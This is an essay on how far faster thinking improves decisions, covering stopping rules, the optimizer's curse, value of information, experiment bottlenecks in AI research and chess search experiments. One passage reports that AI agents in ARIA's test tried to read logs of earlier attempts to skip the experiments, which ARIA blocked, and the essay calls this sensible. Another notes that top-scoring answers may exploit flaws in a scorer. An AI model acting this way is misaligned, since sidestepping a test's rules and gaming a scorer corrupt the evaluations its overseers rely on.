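A mind that can always run another simulation needs a rule for stopping. The standard rule uses the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from further thinking, minus the loss from the extra time it takes. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits this definition to 1991 work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), however, James Matheson and the mathematician I. J. Good had each proposed the basic idea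 in 1968.

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) gives the rule in two steps. The mind keeps performing whichever computation has the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, and then it takes the action that looks best. A computation has value only if it could change the choice. Someone who has settled on the cheapest of three identical kettles gains nothing by working out how much more the other two cost.

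Suppose the driver loses 20 minutes if she picks the wrong route, and each sample takes her half a second. Going from one sample to three takes one more second and raises her accuracy by 3.3 points, which saves 40 seconds on average. Going from 21 to 23 saves just over a second, so it is barely worth it. Going from 23 to 25 saves less than a second, so she should stop at 23, after 11.5 seconds of thought.

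If she thought a thousand times faster, by the same calculation she should take 773 samples, which would take about 0.4 seconds. Her accuracy would rise from 74% to just under 75%. Better choices would save her about 12 seconds of expected delay and faster thinking another 11, a total of 23 seconds on a decision with 20 minutes at stake.

For simplicity, this example fixes the number of samples in advance, but she could also stop early when the first few agree. Vul and colleagues tested two flexible rules of this kind and found that the average number of samples hardly changed.

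Hay and colleagues proved that any mind following the best possible stopping rule will on average run no more simulations than the value of perfect information (what it would gain by learning exactly how good every option is) divided by the cost of one simulation. If the driver starts with no idea which route is quicker, perfect information would save her 10 minutes on average. At half a second per simulation, the limit is 1,200. If she thought a thousand times faster, it would be 1.2 million, so a fast mind could still run a huge number of simulations within the limit. The theorem implies only that the total cost of thinking should not, on average, exceed the value of perfect information.

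Applying the rule exactly is hard. Hay and colleagues show that the obvious shortcut, asking whether one more simulation would be worth the effort, tends to end the thinking too soon. After two samples that both favor the bridge, a third can't change the driver's choice, so the shortcut gives it no value, even though the next three together might change it. Working out the best sequence of computations can take more effort than it saves, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a good reasoner may do better by not reasoning about its reasoning at all.

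Even a rough estimate of which options are worth examining can help as much as a large increase in speed. Russell wrote a program for the board game Othello that estimated the value of examining each further position, and matched it against a standard search that scored positions the same way. His program won six of eight games against a search that looked six moves ahead, examining about 76,000 positions while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games are few, and estimating values takes time too, so this doesn't mean that the program ran 60 times faster. But it does show that a mind can waste nearly all of a 60-fold speed advantage by thinking about the wrong things.

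### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A mind that compares more options is also more likely to choose one it has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a family uses photographs to estimate how much they would enjoy each of several holiday cottages, then chooses the one with the highest estimate. Their estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The cottage they choose is likely to be one they have overrated, because overrating it helped put it at the top.

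If all the cottages are equally good, the apparent winner's advantage is entirely error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the size of this error. On average, the winner looks 0.56 points too good with two cottages, 0.85 with three, and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation for 200 cottages gives about 2.75.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the options being equal. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best cottage's, and its true value is no higher. So the family overrates the winner by at least as much as they overrate the truly best cottage. Since their estimate for the truly best cottage is correct on average, their estimate for the winner is correct or too high on average.

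A chooser can be disappointed without having chosen badly. If 200 cottages are equally good, the family expects too much of the one it picks, but it couldn't have chosen better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this point in terms of regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. A chooser who picks the best option has no regret, however wrong the forecast was.

More options can still improve the choice when every estimate is equally noisy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the winner's real advantage over the average option as its apparent advantage multiplied by the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences. If the cottages' real quality varies as much as the errors do, that share is half. The best-looking of two cottages then appears 0.8 points better than average and really is 0.4 points better. The best-looking of 200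 appears 3.9 points better and really is 1.9 points better, so the family gets a much better cottage, although it falls further short of its estimate.

The curse does worsen the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the family has stayed in one cottage before and knows it is worth exactly 7 points. Every unfamiliar cottage is worth 6, but they can only estimate this from photographs, again with an error of about one point. If they look at two unfamiliar cottages, there is a 29% chance that at least one will appear better than 7 and lead them to choose a worse cottage. If they look at 200, this is practically certain.

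One way a mind can protect itself against noisy estimates is to simulate each option several times and average the results, as long as the errors are independent. Four runs per option halve the noise. According to the corrected figures that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, a chooser facing three options spaced one unit of noise apart picks the best one 73% of the time. Halving the noise puts the options two units apart, and the chance rises to 92%. A fast mind has time for these reruns, so this is a real benefit of speed.

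The other protection, which Smith and Winkler recommend, is to pull each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, moving the noisiest furthest. If the family knew that unfamiliar cottages are nearly always worth about 6, an estimate of 8.75 would hardly change their view. With this correction, looking at more options can't make the choice worse on average. But the correction requires probabilities, and Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where to get them. A mind that misjudges how reliable its estimates are will correct them by the wrong amount.

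### Errors that every simulation shares

Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel. An error that is built into the model itself turns up in every simulation. If each simulated outcome has a random error with standard deviation σ, plus a fixed error *b*, then after *n* runs:

average squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*

More runs shrink only the second part. If σ is 10 minutes and *b* is 3, a single run is typically wrong by 10.4 minutes, the average of 100 runs by 3.2, and the average of a million runs by 3.

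This can make a fast mind err more often than a slow one. Suppose the driver believes that both lanes of the tunnel are open, when one has been shut for a month. All her simulated tunnel trips are therefore 10 minutes too short. On average the tunnel seems 4 minutes quicker than the bridge, but it is 6 minutes slower. The traffic she imagines varies from one simulation to the next, which changes the apparent difference by about 20 minutes either way. If she compares the routes in one simulation, she picks the tunnel 58% of the time. Running more simulations averages out the random variation that sometimes led her to pick the bridge, so she picks the tunnel 84% of the time after 25 simulations and practically always after 1,000.

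Not every shared error affects the choice. In Smith and Winkler's example, a company compares ways to develop an oil field, all of which depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too profitable, but the ranking may well be right. The company would go wrong in deciding whether to drill at all. The driver chooses the wrong route because her error affects only one of the routes and is larger than the real difference in their travel times. If she had underestimated the tunnel trip by 3 minutes instead of 10, the bridge would still have looked better, and more simulations would have helped her choose it.

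Searching more widely can also lead a mind to options where its model is least accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which a treatment's benefit peaks at a certain strength and then collapses to zero at full strength. The chooser's model fits the data well overall but misses the collapse, so it recommends full strength. If the peak is at 90% strength, the model predicts 95% of the best achievable benefit, but the patient gets none. Checking the model against held-back data doesn't prevent this error. A chooser that considered only a few moderate strengths would have avoided the range where the model fails.

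A larger search tends to choose an option ranked higher by estimated value. On average, the top-ranked of two random options sits at the 67th percentile of all the options, and the top-ranked of 200 at the 99.5th. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which studies AI systems that write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, shows that the true quality of the chosen answer depends only on how good answers at each rank really are. If the very highest scores tend to go to answers that exploit a flaw in the scoring, quality can rise with the number of candidates at first and then fall. If the scoring can't separate the candidates at all, extra ones add nothing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Using a judge that ranks them correctly yields 0.90, while using one that gives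 all four the same top score leaves a random pick, which averages 0.74.

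## What thinking cannot supply: evidence from the world

The driver who believed that both lanes of the tunnel were open could have run a million simulations without discovering that one was shut, but could have learned it by glancing at a road sign. Missing facts of this kind also caused the 25% of errors that remained after unlimited sampling in the two-route model.

### What one observation is worth

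The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from a new observation of the world. Suppose again that the driver gives the bridge a 70% chance of being quicker, and that the wrong route takes 20 minutes longer. She could decide in three ways:

- If she imagines the traffic once and follows that sample, she is right 58% of the time and loses 8.4 minutes on average.
- If she thinks without limit, and the thinking takes no time, she is right 70% of the time and loses 6 minutes.
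- If she follows a traffic report that names the quicker route 90% of the time, she loses 2 minutes.

Unlimited thought saves her 2.4 minutes compared with a single sample. The report then saves another 4 minutes, minus the time she spends reading it. Even if she did no thinking, following the report would serve her better than unlimited thought alone.

An observation, like a computation, has value only if it could change the choice. If the report were right only 65% of the time and recommended the tunnel, the bridge would still have a 56% chance of being quicker. She would take the bridge whatever the report recommended, so the report would have no value to her.

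Thinking faster helps a mind choose what to observe. A fast mind could compare a hundred sources of traffic news and work out which was most likely to change its plans, but it would still have to wait for that source's page to load.

### How much the data already contain

The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this limit. If a conclusion depends on the world only through a fixed set of observations, it carries no more information about the world than the observations do, however they are processed.

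Suppose a security camera takes a blurred picture of a number plate, and the last character could be an 8 or a B. Software can sharpen the blur into a crisp 8, but if a B would have left the same blur, the 8 is a guess. A detective can rule out the 8 if she knows that plates in that country always end in a letter, but that knowledge comes from earlier observation.

The inequality limits what anyone could get out of the data, but it doesn't imply that people come close to that limit, and Yudkowsky thinks they fall absurdly short of it. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), flickering stars send one bit per second to an Earth where potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than on ours. Each picture contains about four million bits (half a megabyte) and takes about seven weeks to arrive, with a new one every ten years. From the first few, physicists work out much of the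 physics of the senders' universe.

Half a billion years on Earth pass in three of the senders' days, so the ten years between pictures last about five milliseconds for them. The humans in the story are therefore the fast minds, and they learn far more from each picture than the senders expect.

Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty halvings reduce a million equally likely possibilities to about one, and half a megabyte allows up to four million halvings. He argues that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

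A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Three frames also fit many other explanations. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could attract everything equally. More frames of the same fall soon stop helping, because frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

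To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the slightest draught. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but it would still have needed the experiments.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky claims that the ideal reasoner would *think of* general relativity, though perhaps without ranking it first, while titotal asks whether the reasoner would have good reason to *believe* it. On the second question, which is the one that matters for most decisions, titotal seems clearly right, because a mind that has thought of many theories still has to choose one to act on.

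*That Alien Message* even contains an example of this. Two theories of the first picture survive ten years of study, and the best minds on Earth can't decide between them. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out the leading versions of one theory.

Sometimes the answer was already in the data. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, uses general relativity as an example. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. (The page gives the wait as eight years, but Einstein had finished the theory less than four years earlier.) The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so a careful reasoner could have accepted it before the eclipse. Observation was still necessary, because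 the oddity was tiny and astronomers had needed generations of precise measurements to find it.

### Forecasts that run out

In some systems, even very good observations are soon out of date. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that any error in measuring the present multiplies until the forecast is worthless. If the error doubles at a steady rate, the forecast lasts for:

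horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest useful error ÷ measurement error)

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, that the thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and that a forecast is useless once it is off by 6.4 degrees. The error can double six times before reaching that limit, so the forecast is useful for 12 days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings and extend the forecast to about 32 days. Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

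A forecaster who thought a thousand times faster but had the same thermometers would finish her forecasts sooner, but their horizon would still be 12 days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the one in this example, because errors in small features such as thunderclouds grow much faster than errors in large ones.

Speed has other uses. A fast forecaster could run thousands of forecasts from slightly different starting points, as weather services do with dozens, and see how much they disagree. She would then know when not to trust them, which helps someone deciding whether to harvest today. Many plans don't need a long forecast. A sailor, for example, can adjust the sail as he feels each gust, even though he can't predict the gusts an hour ahead.

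### Waiting for experiments

Observations also take time, and for a fast mind, waiting for them can take up most of a project. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

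This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking in place of the parallel work and waiting in place of the steps that nobody can hurry. If 30% of a project is waiting for experiments, thinking 30 times faster speeds it up by 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/30), or about 3.1 times. Unlimited speed would make it 3.3 times faster. The share spent waiting matters a great deal:

| Share spent waiting | Thinking 30 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Unlimited speed |
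|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviews published by the research organisation Forethought, AI researchers estimated the effect for their own field. The interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each person at their company replaced by 30 digital copies who had the same skills but thought 30 times faster. The company would then do 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power for experiments kept growing only at its usual rate.

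Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for computers, so more thinkers would not help enormously. Their estimates for the overall pace of progress varied widely:

| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years of progress in 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 |
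| 4 | 10 years in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 |

The fourth researcher expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, which implies the rest would come much more slowly, perhaps because the easy gains would run out.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what the five researchers disagreed about. If thinking 30 times faster were the only change, a twofold speed-up would mean that AI research spends about 48% of its time on work that faster thinking can't speed up. A twentyfold speed-up would mean less than 2%. Nobody in the interviews measured that share. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks, and think the group best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The numbers are educated guesses from interviews in March 2024, before AI agents did much of this work.

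### Needing fewer or faster experiments

The table of speed-ups assumes that the waiting stays the same however well the mind thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption. They concede that experiments may limit a fast AI, but expect the limit to be much weaker than it first appears, because a mind can spend thought to save waiting. Their supplement lists several ways to do this:

- notice that old data already answer the question
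- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests side by side
- combine several experiments into one and untangle the results afterwards
- build equipment that runs experiments faster
- design something that will work whichever of the ten best guesses is true, and skip the test

Amdahl's law shows how much shorter waits could help. In the project that was 30% waiting, a mind thinking 30 times faster finished 3.1 times faster overall. Halving the waiting as well would raise that speedup to 5.8, and cutting the waiting to a tenth would raise it to nearly 19. Making the mind's thinking infinitely fast instead would raise the speedup by only 8%, to 3.3. So a very fast mind should spend much of its extra thought on getting answers from the world sooner.

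Two of the five researchers thought that eliminating bugs would make experiments two to five times faster. They counted experiments that turned out to address the wrong question as bugs. Another put the gain at 5%. Several liked the idea of running more small experiments, for which writing the code takes most of the time. But small experiments can mislead, because some techniques work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves larger language models but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

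Running tests side by side has a similar weakness. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of nine such tests is right 90% of the time, and all nine can finish in the time of one. But the 90% figure holds only if the tests' errors are independent. Nine tests on mice can all be wrong about people because of the same difference between mice and people. Some tests also can't be quick. To find out whether a drug causes harm after five years, someone has to wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the harm. Confirming that the sign is reliable takes five years the first time.

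The supplement's best historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years using better methods. This shows people finding and removing a bottleneck, but the project still took only 13% less time than planned, and most of that time passed before the better methods were ready.

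Even when experiments are fast, a mind has to choose the right ones. ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It put AI agents into five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature, and let them run experiments with virtual instruments for up to 24 hours. In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three of the five, and some laws were not found by any model ARIA tried.

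These agents did not have to wait for cells to grow or metal to cool, so they probably missed laws because they chose experiments poorly or misinterpreted the results. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, though, and newer models have come out since June. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments. ARIA had to block this to keep the test fair, but it was a sensible way to get information with less effort.

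### What AI companies have measured

By 2026, AI companies could compare these predictions with their own records. Most of their experiments consist of training and testing models on computers, so faster chips would shorten the experiments as well as the thinking, which is not true of a drug trial. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the whole industry was short of computing power and that everyone wished they had twice what they had planned for.

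In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs went wrong.

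DeepMind's index of model performance, based on 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no speed-up or a moderate one. DeepMind's overall conclusion rested on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

Six weeks later, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, which covers the same interview, adds that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and did not explain how the lab applies self-improvement. His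 account and the October report could both be true, since AI can contribute a lot to each model without making progress measurably faster than before. But he gave no figure for the speed-up, so the October report is better evidence of whether progress has become faster.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. It observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to experiments.

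A twofold speed-up is still much smaller than the increase in code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has applied reasoning like Amdahl's law to this figure. If half of a developer's job was something other than coding, and every piece of code needed its share of that other work, infinitely fast coding could only double the output. An eightfold increase means the other work took less than an eighth of the time, it sped up too, or developers now produce a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before.

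AI companies are also trying some of the remedies on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. Google released four of its small Flash models in 106 days, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) explains that small models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test different approaches at once. DeepMind researchers have built a system called Dream-RSI, which turns the records of past experiments into simulators. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, the system can try thousands of search strategies in them without repeating all the expensive runs. This could get much more out of old experiments, but by the data-processing inequality, the simulators can't contain more information about the world than those records and whatever else went into building them.

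### Mathematics, where no observation is missing

Mathematics is the clearest case where thinking alone can be enough. A theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians have already accepted, so finding a proof requires no new measurements, and a computer can check it.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, stayed open for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

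The data-processing inequality does not rule out such a proof, because the axioms already determine the answer. Mathematicians lacked the right chain of reasoning. The proof shows that computation can resolve a famous question without new evidence from the world. It doesn't show how much speed contributed, since Alpöge guided the approach and Claude also needed great mathematical skill.

Extra attempts at a proof are safer than extra options in most decisions, because the checker can reject every wrong proof, however convincing it looks. Someone who compares 200 holiday cottages has no such check and may choose one that only looks good in the photographs. If each independent attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. A faster mind gets through those attempts sooner, but this helps only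 if it is capable of finding the proof at all.

Thinking alone can solve only part of most practical problems. An engineer can prove that a bridge design satisfies the equations, but she has to drill to find out whether the ground under the piers is as firm as she assumed.

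## Experiments on game-playing programs given more search

Chess players can see the whole position, so a player who could think for long enough would never make a mistake. Researchers can also run two copies of the same program, give one more time, and count how many games each wins. Games therefore allow an unusually direct test of whether simulating more options leads to better choices.

### The cost of looking one move further

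A traditional chess program looks ahead by building a tree. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and stops at some depth. An evaluation function gives each final position a score that estimates who is winning. The program then uses a procedure called minimax, which works backwards through the tree and assumes each player picks the move with the best score for their own side.

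A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. If a move means one turn by one player, looking four moves ahead requires 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions, and looking eight moves ahead requires 2.3 trillion. The extra depth from a faster machine is therefore:

extra moves = log(speed-up) ÷ log(moves considered per turn)

With 35 moves per turn, a millionfold speed-up gives 3.9 extra moves, or about two turns for each player.

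Pruning lets a program search further with the same amount of computation. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that another move lets the opponent win its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because one good reply is enough to rule it out. At best, pruning reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root, as if each player had about six moves to choose from instead of 35. A millionfold speed-up then lets the program look nearly eight moves further ahead.

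*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes a chess algorithm that Alan Turing designed and had to work through by hand, because no computer could yet run it. Looking two moves ahead took him 15 to 30 minutes, while a computer in 2017 would have needed less than 5 milliseconds. That is a speed-up of at least 180,000 times, but without pruning it would extend the search by only about three and a half moves.

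Neural networks can narrow the tree much further. In programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, a network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The search mostly examines moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. If this left three serious candidates per turn, a millionfold speed-up would let the program look more than twelve moves further ahead, though the search might neglect the best move.

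A learned evaluation also removes the need for some of the search depth. A program that only counts pieces has to search until the queen is captured, but a network that has learned to recognize a trapped queen can give the position a low score several moves earlier. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined more than 100 million positions a second. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, a more complex game, while evaluating orders of magnitude fewer.

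### Sixty years of faster chess computers

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, which corresponds to a score of about 80% against the slower version. For Go, they found a gain of 246 points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar estimate of 200 points when planning its hardware.

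Programmers were finding better ways to search and evaluate positions during the same decades in which computers got faster, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Thompson and colleagues calculate that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but if software improved in step with hardware, some of that 88% is due to better software. They also cite a study estimating that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, which had a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's power.

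### One program with more searches

A better test keeps the program fixed and changes only how much it searches. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.3 million weights for two and a half days by having it play against itself. He tested the finished program with different numbers of searches per move, where one search follows a line of play to a new position and evaluates it. He rated the program by playing it against Stockfish 13, a strong chess program, limited to a fixed number of positions per move.

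| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

Search added nearly 1,600 points, enough to raise a program from the level of a club player to above that of any human. The first 100 searches added half of that, and the last 90,000 added only 137 points.

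The exact gains are uncertain. Braun tested each setting against two versions of Stockfish, and the table uses whichever gave the closer match. With the ratings from the weaker opponents, the last tenfold increase is worth 179 points and the one before it 245, so the returns still diminish. At 100,000 searches, the program ran 16 searches at once to save time, and each started without the results of the other 15. This can waste effort, so 100,000 searches run one after another might have gained somewhat more.

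### Knowledge against speed

Braun also trained a smaller network, with 13.4 times fewer weights, on 20 million positions saved from the main program's games. It reached 2,697 points with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000. The full network reached 2,925 with only 1,000 searches.

That comparison slightly favors the full network, because the ratings come from different opponents. Against the version of Stockfish that the small network faced, the full network scored 67% with 1,000 searches, while the small one scored 49.5% with 10,000 and 73% with 100,000. So the small network needed between 10 and 100 times as many searches to play equally well.

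A smaller network runs faster, but in an earlier test by Braun the extra speed was far too small to make up for weaker play. Braun compared two networks, one 13 times the size of the other. The small network completed 186 searches in the time the large one took for 64, but it was still 166 points weaker. It needed 850 searches to match the large network. Closing a gap like this probably takes a larger speed advantage when both networks already search deeply, since each further tenfold increase in search adds fewer points.

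Elo ratings measure results, and a player can make many errors and still win. In endgames with few pieces, however, computers have worked out the correct result of every position, so researchers can count the errors themselves. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested the program Leela Chess Zero on 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for nine kinds of endgame gives these totals:

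| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (early in training) | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

This is some of the clearest evidence that simulating more options prevents errors. With 400 simulations, the weak network made 12 times fewer mistakes and the strong one 67 times fewer. But the strong network without search made far fewer mistakes than the weak one with 400 simulations. Search and knowledge seem to reinforce each other here, since search reduced the strong network's mistakes by a larger factor.

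### Chess with hidden pieces

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first program to play the game better than any human. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

They also matched copies of Obscuro against each other, giving one copy twice as long per move, with 10,000 games in each match:

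| Seconds per move | Score of the slower-playing copy |
|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% |
| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% |
| 8 against 4 | 52.4% |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% |

The gains from the eight doublings convert to about 240 Elo points in total. Obscuro therefore needed 256 times as much time for an improvement that, in the historical data on ordinary chess, went with a tenfold increase.

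Hidden pieces may contribute to the decline, since no amount of thought reveals where they are, but ordinary chess shows diminishing returns too. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) had the program Fritz 6 play more than 17,000 games against itself, usually with one side looking one move further ahead. As both sides searched deeper, the side with the extra move won less often and drew more often, while its rate of losses stayed about the same. One likely reason is that the shallower side made fewer mistakes serious enough to lose a game. Separating the effect of hidden pieces would require running comparable programs on both versions of chess.

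Zhang and Sandholm also tested how much Obscuro depends on its Stockfish evaluation function. They replaced it with a simple formula that counts the pieces and the squares each player can see. The original scored 81.9% against this version, a difference of about 260 Elo points, so the better evaluation raised the program's rating slightly more than all eight doublings of time did.

### When deeper search gives worse moves

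More search can also make a program play worse. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of games, deeper search makes a program's choices more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

It happens because minimax can amplify errors in the evaluation. Suppose a player has 35 moves that all lose, and the evaluation misjudges 10% of positions at random. The chance that at least one move looks like a win is 97%. The program assumes the player would choose that move, so it wrongly scores the position as a win. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, which also affected the choice among holiday cottages.

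In the simplest of Nau's games, each player always has two moves, and whenever the choice matters, one is right and the other wrong. If the evaluation can only say "win" or "loss" and is wrong 10% of the time, his model gives these results:

| Moves searched ahead | Chance of choosing the right move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 7 | 64% |
| Very many | 50% |

As the search gets deeper, both moves increasingly often receive the same score, which forces the program to choose at random.

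Chess programs, however, had been improving with deeper search for years. Nau concluded that something in chess usually overrides the pathology, and later researchers identified several features that do so:

- **Nearby positions are similar.** In Nau's model, the evaluation's errors in neighbouring positions are unrelated. In chess, a player who is a rook ahead will usually still be a rook ahead two moves later. According to *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005), this is the most common explanation. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) adds that if each move changes a position's value only a little and the evaluation uses a continuous scale, the pathology disappears.
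- **Some games end early.** Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search hurt when the function could recognise wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognise them at various depths. A chess program can find a checkmate after three moves or thirty.
- **Scores are finely graded.** An evaluation with only a few possible values produces many ties, while chess programs can distinguish a slight advantage from a slightly larger one.

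Looking further ahead can sometimes lead to worse decisions even in chess. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations where this happens in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that the kind of search AlphaGo uses can have the same problem in artificial games. In an extreme case, the problem occurs even when positions are evaluated perfectly, because the search spreads its effort too evenly and averages good lines of play with bad ones.

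Haque and colleagues describe an endgame position in which Leela's network chose a winning pawn move without any search. With up to 1,600 simulations, the program chose a king move that only drew, because the network overrated the resulting position. With 2,700 or more simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm that the pawn move won, and the program switched back to it.

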